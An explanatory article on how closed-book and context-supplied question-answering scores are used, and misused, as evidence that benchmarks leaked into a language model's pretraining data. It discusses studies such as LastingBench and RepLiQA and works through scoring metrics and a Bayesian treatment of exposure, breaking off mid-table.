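# What Closed-Book and Context-Supplied Scores Reveal About a Language Model's Pretraining Data

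## What do closed-book and context-supplied scores measure?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare language models. Many benchmarks also include a passage containing the answer to each question, so researchers can test a model with and without the passages. The closed-book score is the model's accuracy when it gets only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. The context-supplied score is its accuracy when it also gets the passage. Comparing the two shows roughly how many answers the model can recall and how many it needs the passage to find. Some researchers also treat the closed-book score as a clue to whether the benchmark was in the model's training data, which developers often keep private.

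### How a model comes to hold facts

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of its training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Post-training then changes the same weights so that the model follows instructions and gives answers people prefer, using example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) distinguishes both stages from methods that are applied while a finished model handles a request and don't change its weights.

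In practice the boundary between the stages is blurry. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of a fully open model family: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, a stage on long documents, and then post-training. They chose the midtraining data partly to improve answers to general-knowledge questions, and deliberately included instruction data. A model can therefore be trained on text in question-and-answer form well before post-training starts, and we can't tell from a closed-book score which stage supplied a fact.

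A language model stores facts in its weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates this with a sentence about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. A model that has learned to fill in the missing words of such sentences can later give the date when asked. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall this way, without a supplied passage.

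Closed-book scores can fall sharply when a model lacks that knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with counterparts trained on anonymised text so that they would pick up few facts. On the SQuAD benchmark, an ordinary three-billion-parameter model answered 39.7% of questions correctly without being given a passage, while its counterpart answered 1.9% correctly.

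In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system compares the question with an index of passages and places the few that look most relevant in the model's prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using an index of 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. They called the index "non-parametric memory", as opposed to the parametric memory in the model's weights. Unlike the weights, the index is easy to replace. In a small test that Türkoğlu recounts, a 2016 index gave 70% accuracy on who led various countries in 2016 and 4% on who led them in 2018. Swapping the index changed the answers without retraining.

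### One question, asked three ways

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, a paragraph on precipitation explains that droplets merge by colliding with "other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". The reference answer to the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" is "within a cloud".

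In the closed-book setting, the model receives only that question. A correct answer must come from parametric knowledge or a good guess, and the answer here is not hard to guess.

In the gold-context setting, the prompt contains the passage known to hold the answer, here the whole precipitation paragraph, followed by the question. This mostly tests reading, though a model that misreads the paragraph can still fall back on knowledge stored in its parameters.

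With retrieved passages, the prompt holds whatever the search system found, which might be the same paragraph or a page about hail damage with nothing about where droplets collide. The score measures searching and reading together, along with some recall. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of the questions right on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries.

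Papers use the term "open-book" in different ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a prompt that includes a reference text containing the answer, while *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses it for systems that search for text that might contain the answer. As the figures below show, these can be very different tests.

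### Where closed-book testing came from

The exam metaphor goes back to Roberts and colleagues. Most earlier question-answering systems had either received the relevant passage or searched for it. Roberts and colleagues instead fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models, on three benchmarks without the documents that came with the questions. They compared the result to a student who has to memorise everything before a closed-book exam. They wanted to measure how much knowledge a model stores and whether larger models store more. They found that larger models do, with the score on the TriviaQA test set rising from 29.1 for the 220-million-parameter version to 50.1 for the one with 11 billion. They were not trying to detect contamination, a use that came later. In *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, for instance, Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026)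 call the no-context score a "valuable proxy" for overlap with training data.

A closed-book score is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge because the model also has to work out what sort of answer the benchmark requires. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3, without fine-tuning, scored 14.4% on closed-book WebQuestions when the prompt contained no example questions and 41.5% when it opened with a set of worked examples. The weights were identical in both runs. Most of the difference probably comes from showing the model the style of the questions and answers, so a low closed-book score can understate what a model has stored.

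### The context gain

The context gain is the difference between the two scores:

G = A_context − A_closed

A_context is accuracy with the gold context and A_closed is accuracy with the question alone, for the same model, questions and scoring rule. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with fully public pretraining data, on SQuAD questions whose answers they had located in that data. One 1.9-billion-parameter version scored 11.4% closed-book and 67.2% with SQuAD's own paragraphs, so G = 67.2 − 11.4 = 55.8 percentage points.

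Gu and colleagues then replaced SQuAD's paragraph with about 200 words from a training document that also contained the answer. Accuracy fell to 46.5% and G to 35.1 points, even though the model's memory had not changed. The gain depends on how readable and how well matched the passage is, so comparing gains across benchmarks also means comparing their passages.

The choice between gold and retrieved passages matters even more. Alushi and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on eight sets of conversational questions under all three conditions. In their closed-book runs, the model still saw the earlier turns of the conversation. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, for four of the eight sets. The context gains are calculated from those scores.

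| Dataset | Closed-book | Gold context | Basic retrieval | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 28.9 | 83.9 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| TopiOCQA | 34.2 | 59.0 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| QuAC | 19.0 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| QReCC | 35.9 | 54.1 | 36.5 | 18.2 |

On TopiOCQA, retrieval did not improve the score, although supplying the right passage raised it by almost 25 points. The search system had 169,231 passages to choose from, compared with 499 for CoQA, and it seldom ranked the right one near the top. A gap computed from those retrieved passages would suggest that the model didn't benefit from context, when the search had failed to find the right context. G is therefore defined with gold context.

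QuAC and QReCC have nearly the same gain, yet the closed-book score on QReCC is almost twice as high. G is hard to interpret without the closed-book and context-supplied scores, because a gain of 18 or 19 points is compatible with a model that recalls little and reads poorly, and with one that recalls more and reads better.

### How an answer becomes a score

Most question-answering studies compare the words of the model's answer with the words of the reference answer. Before comparing, the standard procedure puts both in lower case and strips out punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"). Exact match then gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. The other measures give partial credit. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. F1 combines them:

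F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers the precipitation question with "inside the cloud itself". After clean-up, the answer is "inside cloud itself" and the reference is "within cloud". They share one word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4.

| Measure | Score for "inside the cloud itself" |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| F1 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.5 |
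| Grading by a model | 1 (correct) |

The last row shows an increasingly common alternative, in which a second language model judges whether the answer is right, given the question and the reference. It should mark this answer correct, as a person would.

Papers can use the same metric name for different scoring rules. Gu and colleagues count an exact match whenever the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's output, so a long sentence containing "within a cloud" would pass their test but fail a strict exact match. Recall has the opposite weakness to strict matching, because it never penalises extra words. Schwöbel and colleagues found that some models tended to repeat the prompt, including its instruction to answer "True" or "False", and so got full marks for recall on every such question.

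A model grader can agree with human graders much more closely than exact match or F1 does. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model grader. On DROP, a benchmark with many numerical answers, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.1% by exact match and 60.6% with that same grader. Much of this gap comes from trivial differences, such as writing "93.5%" where the reference has "93.5". *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists for answers, reports even closer agreement between model and human graders, with a correlation of 0.965 between their F1 scores.

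Word matching may treat the two runs unequally, which would distort the context gain. A model given the paragraph can copy the reference answer, "within a cloud", but without the paragraph it has to produce that wording itself, and "in the clouds" scores zero. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 closed-book answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. The rest included rephrasings and correct answers missing from the benchmark, such as a launch complex at Kennedy where the reference said "Florida". The researchers expected systems with access to documents to be less affected by this problem.

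If so, strict scoring inflates G. The figures from Gu and colleagues only partly support this. For the 1.9-billion-parameter model above, switching from exact match to a model grader raised the closed-book score from 11.4% to 17.3% and the context-supplied score from 67.2% to 73.6%, so G barely changed. For another version of the same size, tested on Natural Questions, the switch reduced G from 31.8 points to 26.6. But they used a lenient form of exact match, and a stricter one could well distort G more.

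### Three kinds of exposure

Someone who says a model "has seen" a benchmark may mean any of three things, and the precipitation question can illustrate them all.

- **Fact exposure**: the fact that answers the question appeared somewhere in the training data. A school website explains that droplets run into ice crystals inside clouds. Its writer may never have heard of SQuAD.
- **Source exposure**: the passage behind the question appeared in the training data. Here that is the Wikipedia paragraph on precipitation, which anyone collecting text from the web is likely to pick up.
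- **Item exposure**: the benchmark's own question and answer appeared in the training data. Somebody's copy of the SQuAD file, with "Where do water droplets collide..." next to "within a cloud", got into the collection.

Item exposure is the only kind of exposure in which the benchmark itself appears in the pretraining data. A closed-book test is supposed to reward a model that learned the answer from the school website, but a model that memorised the benchmark file, answers included, may produce the same few words.

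In SQuAD, source exposure always includes fact exposure, because the answers come from the paragraphs. But a fact can appear in many other texts, so a model can be exposed to it without being exposed to the paragraph. Item exposure doesn't require source exposure either, since a list of questions and answers can circulate without the passages.

Other researchers make similar distinctions under different names. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as leaked information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. They include altered copies, such as paraphrases or files with the answer before the question. They generally don't count training on the test inputs alone, although they expect it to help. That rule is clear for labelling film reviews as positive or negative, where the label is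 not part of the review, but less clear for SQuAD, where the input paragraph contains the answer word for word.

An experimenter can create the conditions separately. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes training several versions of a small model from scratch. One version had only the texts of the test examples added to its training data, while another had the texts, the prompts and the correct answers added.

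Outside such experiments, distinguishing source exposure from item exposure usually means looking at the training data. The GPT-3 researchers ran an automatic search for shared runs of 13 words, which flagged more than 90% of the examples in QuAC, DROP and the second version of SQuAD as possibly contaminated. They then inspected overlaps by hand. In every case they checked, the training data contained the source passage but not the question and its answer.

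## Why would a high closed-book score suggest that a dataset was in the training data?

Alushi and colleagues take one sentence to justify treating the closed-book score as a proxy for overlap with training data. Their reason is that language models train on public data. They leave the rest of the argument unstated, but it presumably runs like this:

1. A model that gets only the question must either recall the answer from training or guess it.
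2. The benchmark's answers are hard to guess, and hard to learn anywhere except from the benchmark or the passages behind it.
3. The model answers many of the questions correctly without the passages.
4. So the benchmark, or the passages behind it, were probably in the training data.

A small context gain supports a similar argument. If adding the passage barely raises the score, the model probably learned the information in it during training.

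The claim that a model must recall or guess is true almost by definition. The claim that the answers are hard to learn elsewhere is weaker, because it is true for some benchmarks and plainly false for others. The conclusion also doesn't specify whether the model saw the questions and answers (item exposure) or only the passages (source exposure).

### Eight conversational datasets

Alushi and colleagues ran the closed-book and gold-context conditions to check first whether retrieval could help on their eight datasets, not to look for contamination. They initially tested Llama 3 8B, then added Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table gives both models' F1 scores.

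| Dataset | Source of passages | Llama, closed-book | Llama, gold context | Gemma, closed-book | Gemma, gold context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Wikipedia and other web pages | 35.9 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 55.1 |
| TopiOCQA | Wikipedia | 34.2 | 59.0 | 25.2 | 61.8 |
| CoQA | Stories, exams, news | 28.9 | 83.9 | 17.2 | 83.2 |
| SQA | Wikipedia tables | 25.1 | 69.6 | 30.1 | 78.6 |
| DoQA | Stack Exchange forums | 21.6 | 38.2 | 28.5 | 52.9 |
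| Doc2Dial | US government benefits sites | 21.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 | 42.7 |
| INSCIT | Wikipedia | 20.5 | 37.2 | 13.8 | 36.6 |
| QuAC | Wikipedia | 19.0 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 47.0 |

The paper concludes from the Llama scores that the model has comparable internal knowledge of every dataset except QReCC and TopiOCQA. It doesn't call those two contaminated or the other six clean, so anyone who cites it for a verdict on a particular dataset is making that inference themselves.

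The Gemma scores make that step look risky. Gemma has more than three times as many parameters as Llama, yet it scores lower on four of the eight datasets. TopiOCQA no longer stands out, and CoQA drops from third place to seventh. The rankings could differ because the two models were trained on different data, but the prompts may also be responsible. The system prompts that Alushi and colleagues list tell the model to rely on the supplied context and the conversation so far, and several explicitly forbid using prior knowledge. They list no separate prompt for the closed-book runs. If those runs used the same instructions, a model that followed them would score badly regardless of what it had learned in training.

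Llama's closed-book score is much higher on QReCC than on QuAC, which is surprising because QReCC takes some of its questions from QuAC. Training on QReCC but not QuAC could explain the difference. So could the edits QReCC's makers made to the questions. They replaced pronouns with names so that each question makes sense by itself, and a question that names its subject is easier to answer from memory, whether or not it was in the training data.

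### What happens when a model has seen the questions

The best evidence for the inference comes from fine-tuning, where researchers can look at the training set. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three benchmarks whose questions had been split at random into training and test sets. No question appeared in both sets word for word, but people often ask the same question in different words. For example, one test question was "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set contained "who played pink in the movie the wall".

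Annotators took 1,000 test questions from each benchmark and looked for paraphrases among the training questions with similar answers. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions had one. Lewis and colleagues then scored several fine-tuned systems separately on the repeated questions, on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, and on questions whose answers had not. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

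| System | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters), closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART with retrieved passages | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |

BART, a language model from Facebook, had learned almost nothing here except the training questions. It scored 26.5 overall, while a program that returned the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7.

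The table also supports treating a small gap between closed-book and context-supplied scores as a sign that a dataset was in the training data. Giving BART retrieved passages added only about 3 points on repeated questions, because the closed-book version already had the answers, but added 24 points on questions with unfamiliar answers. The passages came from a search system, so these differences aren't context gains in the strict sense, but a model that had seen the questions did show both a high closed-book score and a small gap.

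This evidence has limits. In fine-tuning, the model is trained to produce the reference answer to each question, which favours memorisation about as much as any training can. In pretraining, a benchmark file is a tiny part of the data, and the model might be trained on it only once. The groups of questions also differ in difficulty. As Lewis and colleagues note, common answers such as countries and public figures are rarer in the group with unfamiliar answers, and the retrieval systems also did much worse on that group. In a follow-up paper, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues separated new questions that combine familiar elements in new ways from those about unfamiliar entities.

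The larger problem is that these results show only that exposed models score high. Someone examining a commercial model needs to know whether a high score means the model was exposed. On WebQuestions, T5 scored 44.5% on questions that had no paraphrase in the training set, although their answers had appeared there. LastingBench diagnosed memorisation from closed-book scores that were all lower than this.

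### LastingBench

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws the inference more boldly than Alushi and colleagues do. It defines knowledge leakage as answering from memorised training data instead of from the supplied text, and uses three tests to detect it.

- **No context.** The model gets only the question. A correct answer counts as leakage.
- **Rephrased question.** The model gets the context and a reworded question with the same meaning. Getting the original right and the reworded version wrong counts as leakage.
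- **Contradictory question.** The model gets the context and a question altered so that the old answer should no longer be right. Giving the old answer anyway counts as leakage.

GPT-4o wrote the altered questions. The table gives results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue, three benchmarks whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The closed-book columns show the percentage of exact matches. The column for contradictory questions shows how often the model repeated the old answer. The last two columns show how many percentage points the score changed when the question was reworded.

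| Model | Closed-book, HotpotQA | Closed-book, 2WikiMQA | Closed-book, MuSiQue | Contradictory, HotpotQA | Rephrased, HotpotQA | Rephrased, 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 | 18 | −12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 | 13 | −9 | −5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 30 | 13 | not reported | −6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 23 | 14 | 40 | +3 | +10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 27 | 7 | 19 | −7 | −33 |
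| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 28 | 10 | 37 | −3 | +4 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 35 | 12 | 34 | +5 | +17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 28 | 12 | 21 | −12 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 24 | 9 | 29 | −7 | +3 |

Fang and colleagues write that the closed-book scores strongly suggest that models memorised portions of these datasets during pretraining. They offer two reasons why scores are lower on MuSiQue. First, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA are older, so they have had longer to get into training collections. Second, MuSiQue's makers built each question from single-fact questions that depend closely on one another, which ties the question more tightly to its context. Only the first reason concerns exposure. The second would lower the score of a model that had never seen any of the three benchmarks, and the closed-book scores can't separate the two explanations.

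The three tests do not rank the models similarly, as they should if they all detected the same memorisation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA but are the least likely to repeat the old answer to a contradictory question. One would expect this of models with broad knowledge and good reading comprehension. A model that repeats the old answer may simply have poor reading comprehension, since the unaltered context still contains the evidence for that answer.

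The results on rephrased questions are even harder to interpret as a sign of memorisation. On 2WikiMQA, four of the nine models did better on the reworded questions and two did equally well. Phi-4 improved by 17 points. A model that had memorised the benchmark's questions should do best with the original wording, so gains of this size suggest that rewording can change a score substantially for other reasons, such as GPT-4o writing clearer questions. The two Qwen3 models, however, fell by 33 and 25 points from an unusually high 83%, plausibly because they were familiar with the original questions. Yet their closed-book scores on the same benchmark were an unremarkable 27% and 28%, so if they did see 2WikiMQA in training, the closed-book test did not detect it.

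The closed-book score and the context gain can also suggest that different benchmarks were in the training data. With the full context, GPT-4o scored 69% on HotpotQA, 72% on 2WikiMQA and 51% on MuSiQue, gains of 28, 37 and 24 points over its closed-book scores. The closed-book scores make HotpotQA the most suspicious of the three and MuSiQue the least, but MuSiQue is the most suspicious by context gain because its gain is the smallest. That gain is probably small because MuSiQue is hard even with the documents supplied.

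To decide which items to repair, Fang and colleagues count an item as leaked if any one of the three tests is positive. When they tested DeepSeek-R1, this rule flagged 81% of the items in 2WikiMQA, 71% in HotpotQA, 61% in MuSiQue and 77% in MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about single long documents.

These percentages are poor estimates of contamination. Combining three imperfect tests this way adds up their false positives. The description of the method also differs from its pseudocode. In the description, failing a rephrased question counts only if the model got the original right. The pseudocode has no such condition, so a question is flagged even if the model can't answer either version. DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference answer on only 36% of MultiFieldQA questions with the document supplied. For a model at that level, the other 64% would be flagged even if rewording made no difference.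 DeepSeek-R1's score isn't reported, but the high figure for MultiFieldQA could easily come from misreadings and strict scoring.

For each flagged item, Fang and colleagues then rewrote the key evidence to support a different answer that conflicted with what the model had learned, such as "Mars" instead of "Dubai". GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45% with these replacements, and to 49% with random ones. They attributed the drop to the loss of an advantage from memorisation. But a model that learned the true answer from an encyclopedia would also be less likely to answer "Mars". The experiment shows that stored knowledge can override the text a model is given, but not whether that knowledge came from the benchmark.

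### Different conclusions from the same kind of score

Other researchers run the same comparison but disagree about what it means. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, require the least evidence to infer contamination. They tested models on 500 questions from Natural Questions and MuSiQue, each needing one to four supporting documents, both with no context and with the gold documents. Every model scored above zero without context, and they took this as evidence of some contamination.

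Treating a closed-book score as evidence that a dataset was in the training data only makes sense if a model that had never seen the dataset would score zero. One MuSiQue question asks for the nickname of the state where John Kerry's running mate was a senator. A model can work that out from ordinary text about American politics and a list of state nicknames, without having seen MuSiQue. Li and colleagues add that supplying the gold documents substantially improved every model's score, so contamination had not made the context redundant.

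They also found that scores generally fell as the number of supporting documents rose, and concluded that contamination affects questions with several steps less. This may be true, but the same decline would appear without contamination. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of knowing each fact it needs, independently of the others. It will know all the necessary facts for 60% of one-fact questions, 36% of two-fact questions and 13% of four-fact questions.

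*MeMo* (2026), which presents a method for giving models a separate memory, uses the comparison instead to check whether its test datasets really required the documents and whether the models had already memorised the answers. MuSiQue had the highest closed-book scores of the three datasets, which *MeMo* attributes to general knowledge of Wikipedia rather than to a leak. MuSiQue ranks low in LastingBench and high in *MeMo* because the two papers compare it with different datasets. On BrowseComp-Plus, scores were close to zero closed-book and rose sharply once the models had the evidence. *MeMo* takes the large gaps as confirmation that all three datasets were suitable.

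Why a model can answer a question without the source text matters less when the aim is only to clean up a test. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, uses what it calls a closed-book contamination filter. Three models attempted each of 1,604 questions without the case file, with instructions to abstain if unsure. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. Although the filter's name suggests contamination, the paper describes these questions as guessable from prior knowledge. A question that models can answer without the file is a bad test of memory for the file, wherever the answer came from.

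da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, explicitly decline to read closed-book success as direct evidence of memorised text. A correct answer, they point out, could come from general knowledge, earlier exposure to the content, hints in the question or coincidence. They use the score to measure how answerable the questions are without the passage.

Their results also show that a small gap between the two scores can be misleading. They gave models articles from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library in 18 languages, while keeping the questions and answers in English. They also ran a small closed-book test with 36 of the questions and four models. The average F1 without the article was 0.285. Supplying the article in English raised it by 0.147, in Portuguese by 0.087, and in Fon, a West African language, by 0.006. The models, questions and closed-book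 score were the same each time, so the gap varied because the models could read some languages better than others. The Fon result alone could wrongly suggest that the models already knew everything in the articles. With so few questions and no confidence intervals, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between English and Fon is large.

### How much evidence a score provides

da Silva and Eicher are right that closed-book success isn't direct evidence of memorisation. It can still be indirect evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Write "seen" for the hypothesis that the dataset was in the training data and "unseen" for the hypothesis that it was not. Then:

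odds of seen after the score = odds of seen before the score × P(score | seen) / P(score | unseen)

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed score if the dataset was in the training data, divided by the probability of that score if it was not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten. A high score makes the ratio large only if a model that had not seen the dataset would be unlikely to reach that score.

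Most of the papers above never estimate what an unexposed model would score. *LingGym* (2025), a multiple-choice test of linguistic reasoning drawn from reference grammars, comes closer. It gave models only the raw sentences in the languages under test, without the grammatical information that normally comes with them, and compared their accuracy with the 25% expected from blind guessing. All the models beat 25%, so *LingGym* inferred that they had probably seen some of the languages in pretraining. But blind guessing is a low baseline, because a capable model might beat it without having seen the language, by eliminating implausible options or using similarities to languages it knows well.

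Two invented cases show how much the baseline matters. All the numbers in them are made up for illustration.

Suppose a trivia set asks about capitals, films and sports records. A model that never saw the set would be expected to score 45%, because the facts are all over the web. That estimate is uncertain, so we can model the unexposed model's score as a normal distribution centred on 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Exposure would help, but the model wouldn't remember every item, so we can centre an exposed model's score on 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The chance of scoring within a point of 50% is then about 4.3% for an exposed model and 7.0% for an unexposed one. The ratio is 0.6, so a score of 50% is slight evidence *against* exposure, even though half the answers were right. An unexposed model would score within a point of 70% only about 0.35% of the time,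 and an exposed model would be about 12 times as likely to do so.

Suppose a benchmark asks where invented people were born and whom they married, and the facts appear only in documents written for the benchmark. We would expect a model that was not trained on those documents to score 2% through lucky guesses, but the model being tested scores 50%. Nobody knows how much a model trained on the documents would retain, so we can assume it is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100%. Its chance of scoring within a point of 50% is then 2%. A model that was not trained on them is very unlikely to score that high by luck, but it could if the 2% estimate was badly wrong, perhaps because the questions give away their answers. If we put the chance of that at 0.01%, a score near 50% is 200 times as likely from a model trained on the documents as from one that was not.

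The last column below starts from a 20% chance of exposure in each case.

| Invented case | Closed-book score | P(score \| seen) | P(score \| unseen) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 50% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 0.6 | 13% |
| Trivia | 70% | 4.3% | 0.35% | 12 | 75% |
| Invented people | 50% | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 98% |

A score of 50% lowers the chance of exposure for the trivia set but makes exposure almost certain for the set about invented people. Even 12% on the invented people would be stronger evidence of exposure than 50% on the trivia. RepLiQA, a benchmark built on documents about fictitious people and events, is a real dataset like the invented-people set. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are much closer to the trivia set, and GPT-4o's scores of 41% and 27% on them are hard to interpret without an estimate of what a similar model would score if it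 had never seen those datasets.

The ratio also depends on what "seen" means. A model can have learned the facts about the invented people only from the benchmark, its documents, or a copy of either. For a benchmark based on Wikipedia, nearly every large model was probably trained on the source articles, so the useful comparison is between models trained on the benchmark's own questions and models trained only on the articles. Both might score well, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

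*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model often filled in words removed from the entries of ANLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Much of ANLI's text comes from Wikipedia, and the researchers attributed the model's success to familiarity with the source text rather than memorisation of the benchmark. When they searched the public training data of OLMo, a different model, they found a large part of ANLI's source texts but only rarely the benchmark's own entries.

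## Why do some domain-specific datasets score low without context?

The argument for using closed-book scores as a clue to training data relies on a contrast between general and specialised datasets. Without a passage, models often do well on trivia and Wikipedia-based questions but badly on specialised ones, such as questions about one university's admissions. This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the trivia was in the training data and the admissions questions were not.

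The contrast has exceptions. When Alushi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, it scored slightly lower closed-book on two Wikipedia datasets, QuAC and INSCIT, than on Doc2Dial, which is about US government benefits. And when a specialised dataset does score low, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Neither the benchmark nor the documents behind it were in the training data.
- The facts were in the training data, but too rarely for the model to learn them.
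- The question only makes sense beside its document. Nobody can answer "Who was the president in 2019?" without knowing which institution it refers to.
- The model knows the answer but words it differently from the reference, or declines to answer.

A dataset that was in the training data could still score low because of rare facts, unclear questions or strict scoring.

### RepLiQA: questions about invented events

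RepLiQA is the clearest example of a dataset that models had not seen, because its makers invented the facts. For *REPLIQA* (2024), Monteiro, Noël and colleagues hired a data company whose writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, on topics such as cybersecurity news, company policies and regional cuisine. The writers took names from random generators and checked that they didn't belong to real people or places. Other workers then wrote five questions about each document from an automatic summary alone, so about a fifth of the questions had no answer in the full text.

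One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. The question asks which incident on 15 October 2023 showed how insiders contribute to security breaches at schools and universities. The reference answer is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University."

Monteiro and colleagues randomly divided the documents into five sets with the same mix of topics. They released the sets one at a time, in June and December 2024 and in February, April and June 2025. Because the sets are so alike, a model trained on none of them should score about the same on each. They therefore proposed measuring a "leakage gap", a model's score on the first set minus its score on the newest. A clearly positive gap would suggest that the model had trained on the first set. The newest set provides a baseline that most closed-book studies lack, which is the same model's score on equivalent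 questions it has not seen.

All the results in the paper come from the first set, and published results on the later ones are hard to find. The method also can't be relied on for models trained after June 2025, because all five sets have been public since then and those models could have seen any of them.

The table gives recall for the six models that Monteiro and colleagues tested both with and without the documents. For comparison, they used the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with documents that contain the answers.

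| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, closed-book | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |

Removing TriviaQA's documents lowered average recall only from 82.8 to 82.0, and three of the six models did better without them. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the documents contained distracting information. On RepLiQA, average recall fell from 61.3 to 21.5 without the documents. That drop is approximate because the closed-book figures exclude unanswerable questions, while the figures with documents may include them.

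In all three model families, the larger or more expensive model had higher closed-book recall on TriviaQA, but on RepLiQA this was true only of the Mistral models. This pattern would be expected if larger models have memorized more real facts but none of RepLiQA's invented ones.

Even so, closed-book recall on RepLiQA is well above zero. Much of it probably comes from guessing. A model that answered the Greenfield question with "a ransomware attack on a university" would get a recall of 0.8 without knowing anything about the document. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest closed-book recall, but only 8% of the words in its answers matched the reference, so it seems to have raised its recall by writing long answers. A few questions can also be answered from general knowledge, such as what a banshee is an omen of (death).

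Language models may have helped write some of the documents. The data company said its writers used no language models, yet 25 documents end with notes such as "Conclusion omitted as per user request", and about 130 contain unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]". Monteiro and colleagues ran an automatic detector, but the results were inconclusive. Other models would probably guess the contents of model-written documents more easily, so the use of language models is unlikely to explain the low closed-book scores.

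RepLiQA therefore confirms that models score low on clear questions about facts that were not in their training data. The comparison with TriviaQA doesn't establish that TriviaQA's questions were in the training data, because models could have learned the answers from other text.

### Admissions pages and company filings

The facts in most specialised datasets are real, and the documents are often public. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *DomainRAG*, a Chinese benchmark, from 1,686 pages of a university's official admissions website. They chose the subject because they expected models to know little about it. For the main set of 90 questions, they gave ChatGPT passages from the site, told it to write questions that nobody could answer without the passages, and corrected the results by hand.

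They scored the answers by strict exact match and by a looser version that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. The table omits a seventh model, Baichuan2-33B, because it had a built-in search system, so it wasn't really closed-book.

| Model | Loose, closed-book | Loose, gold context | Strict, closed-book | Strict, gold context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.7% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
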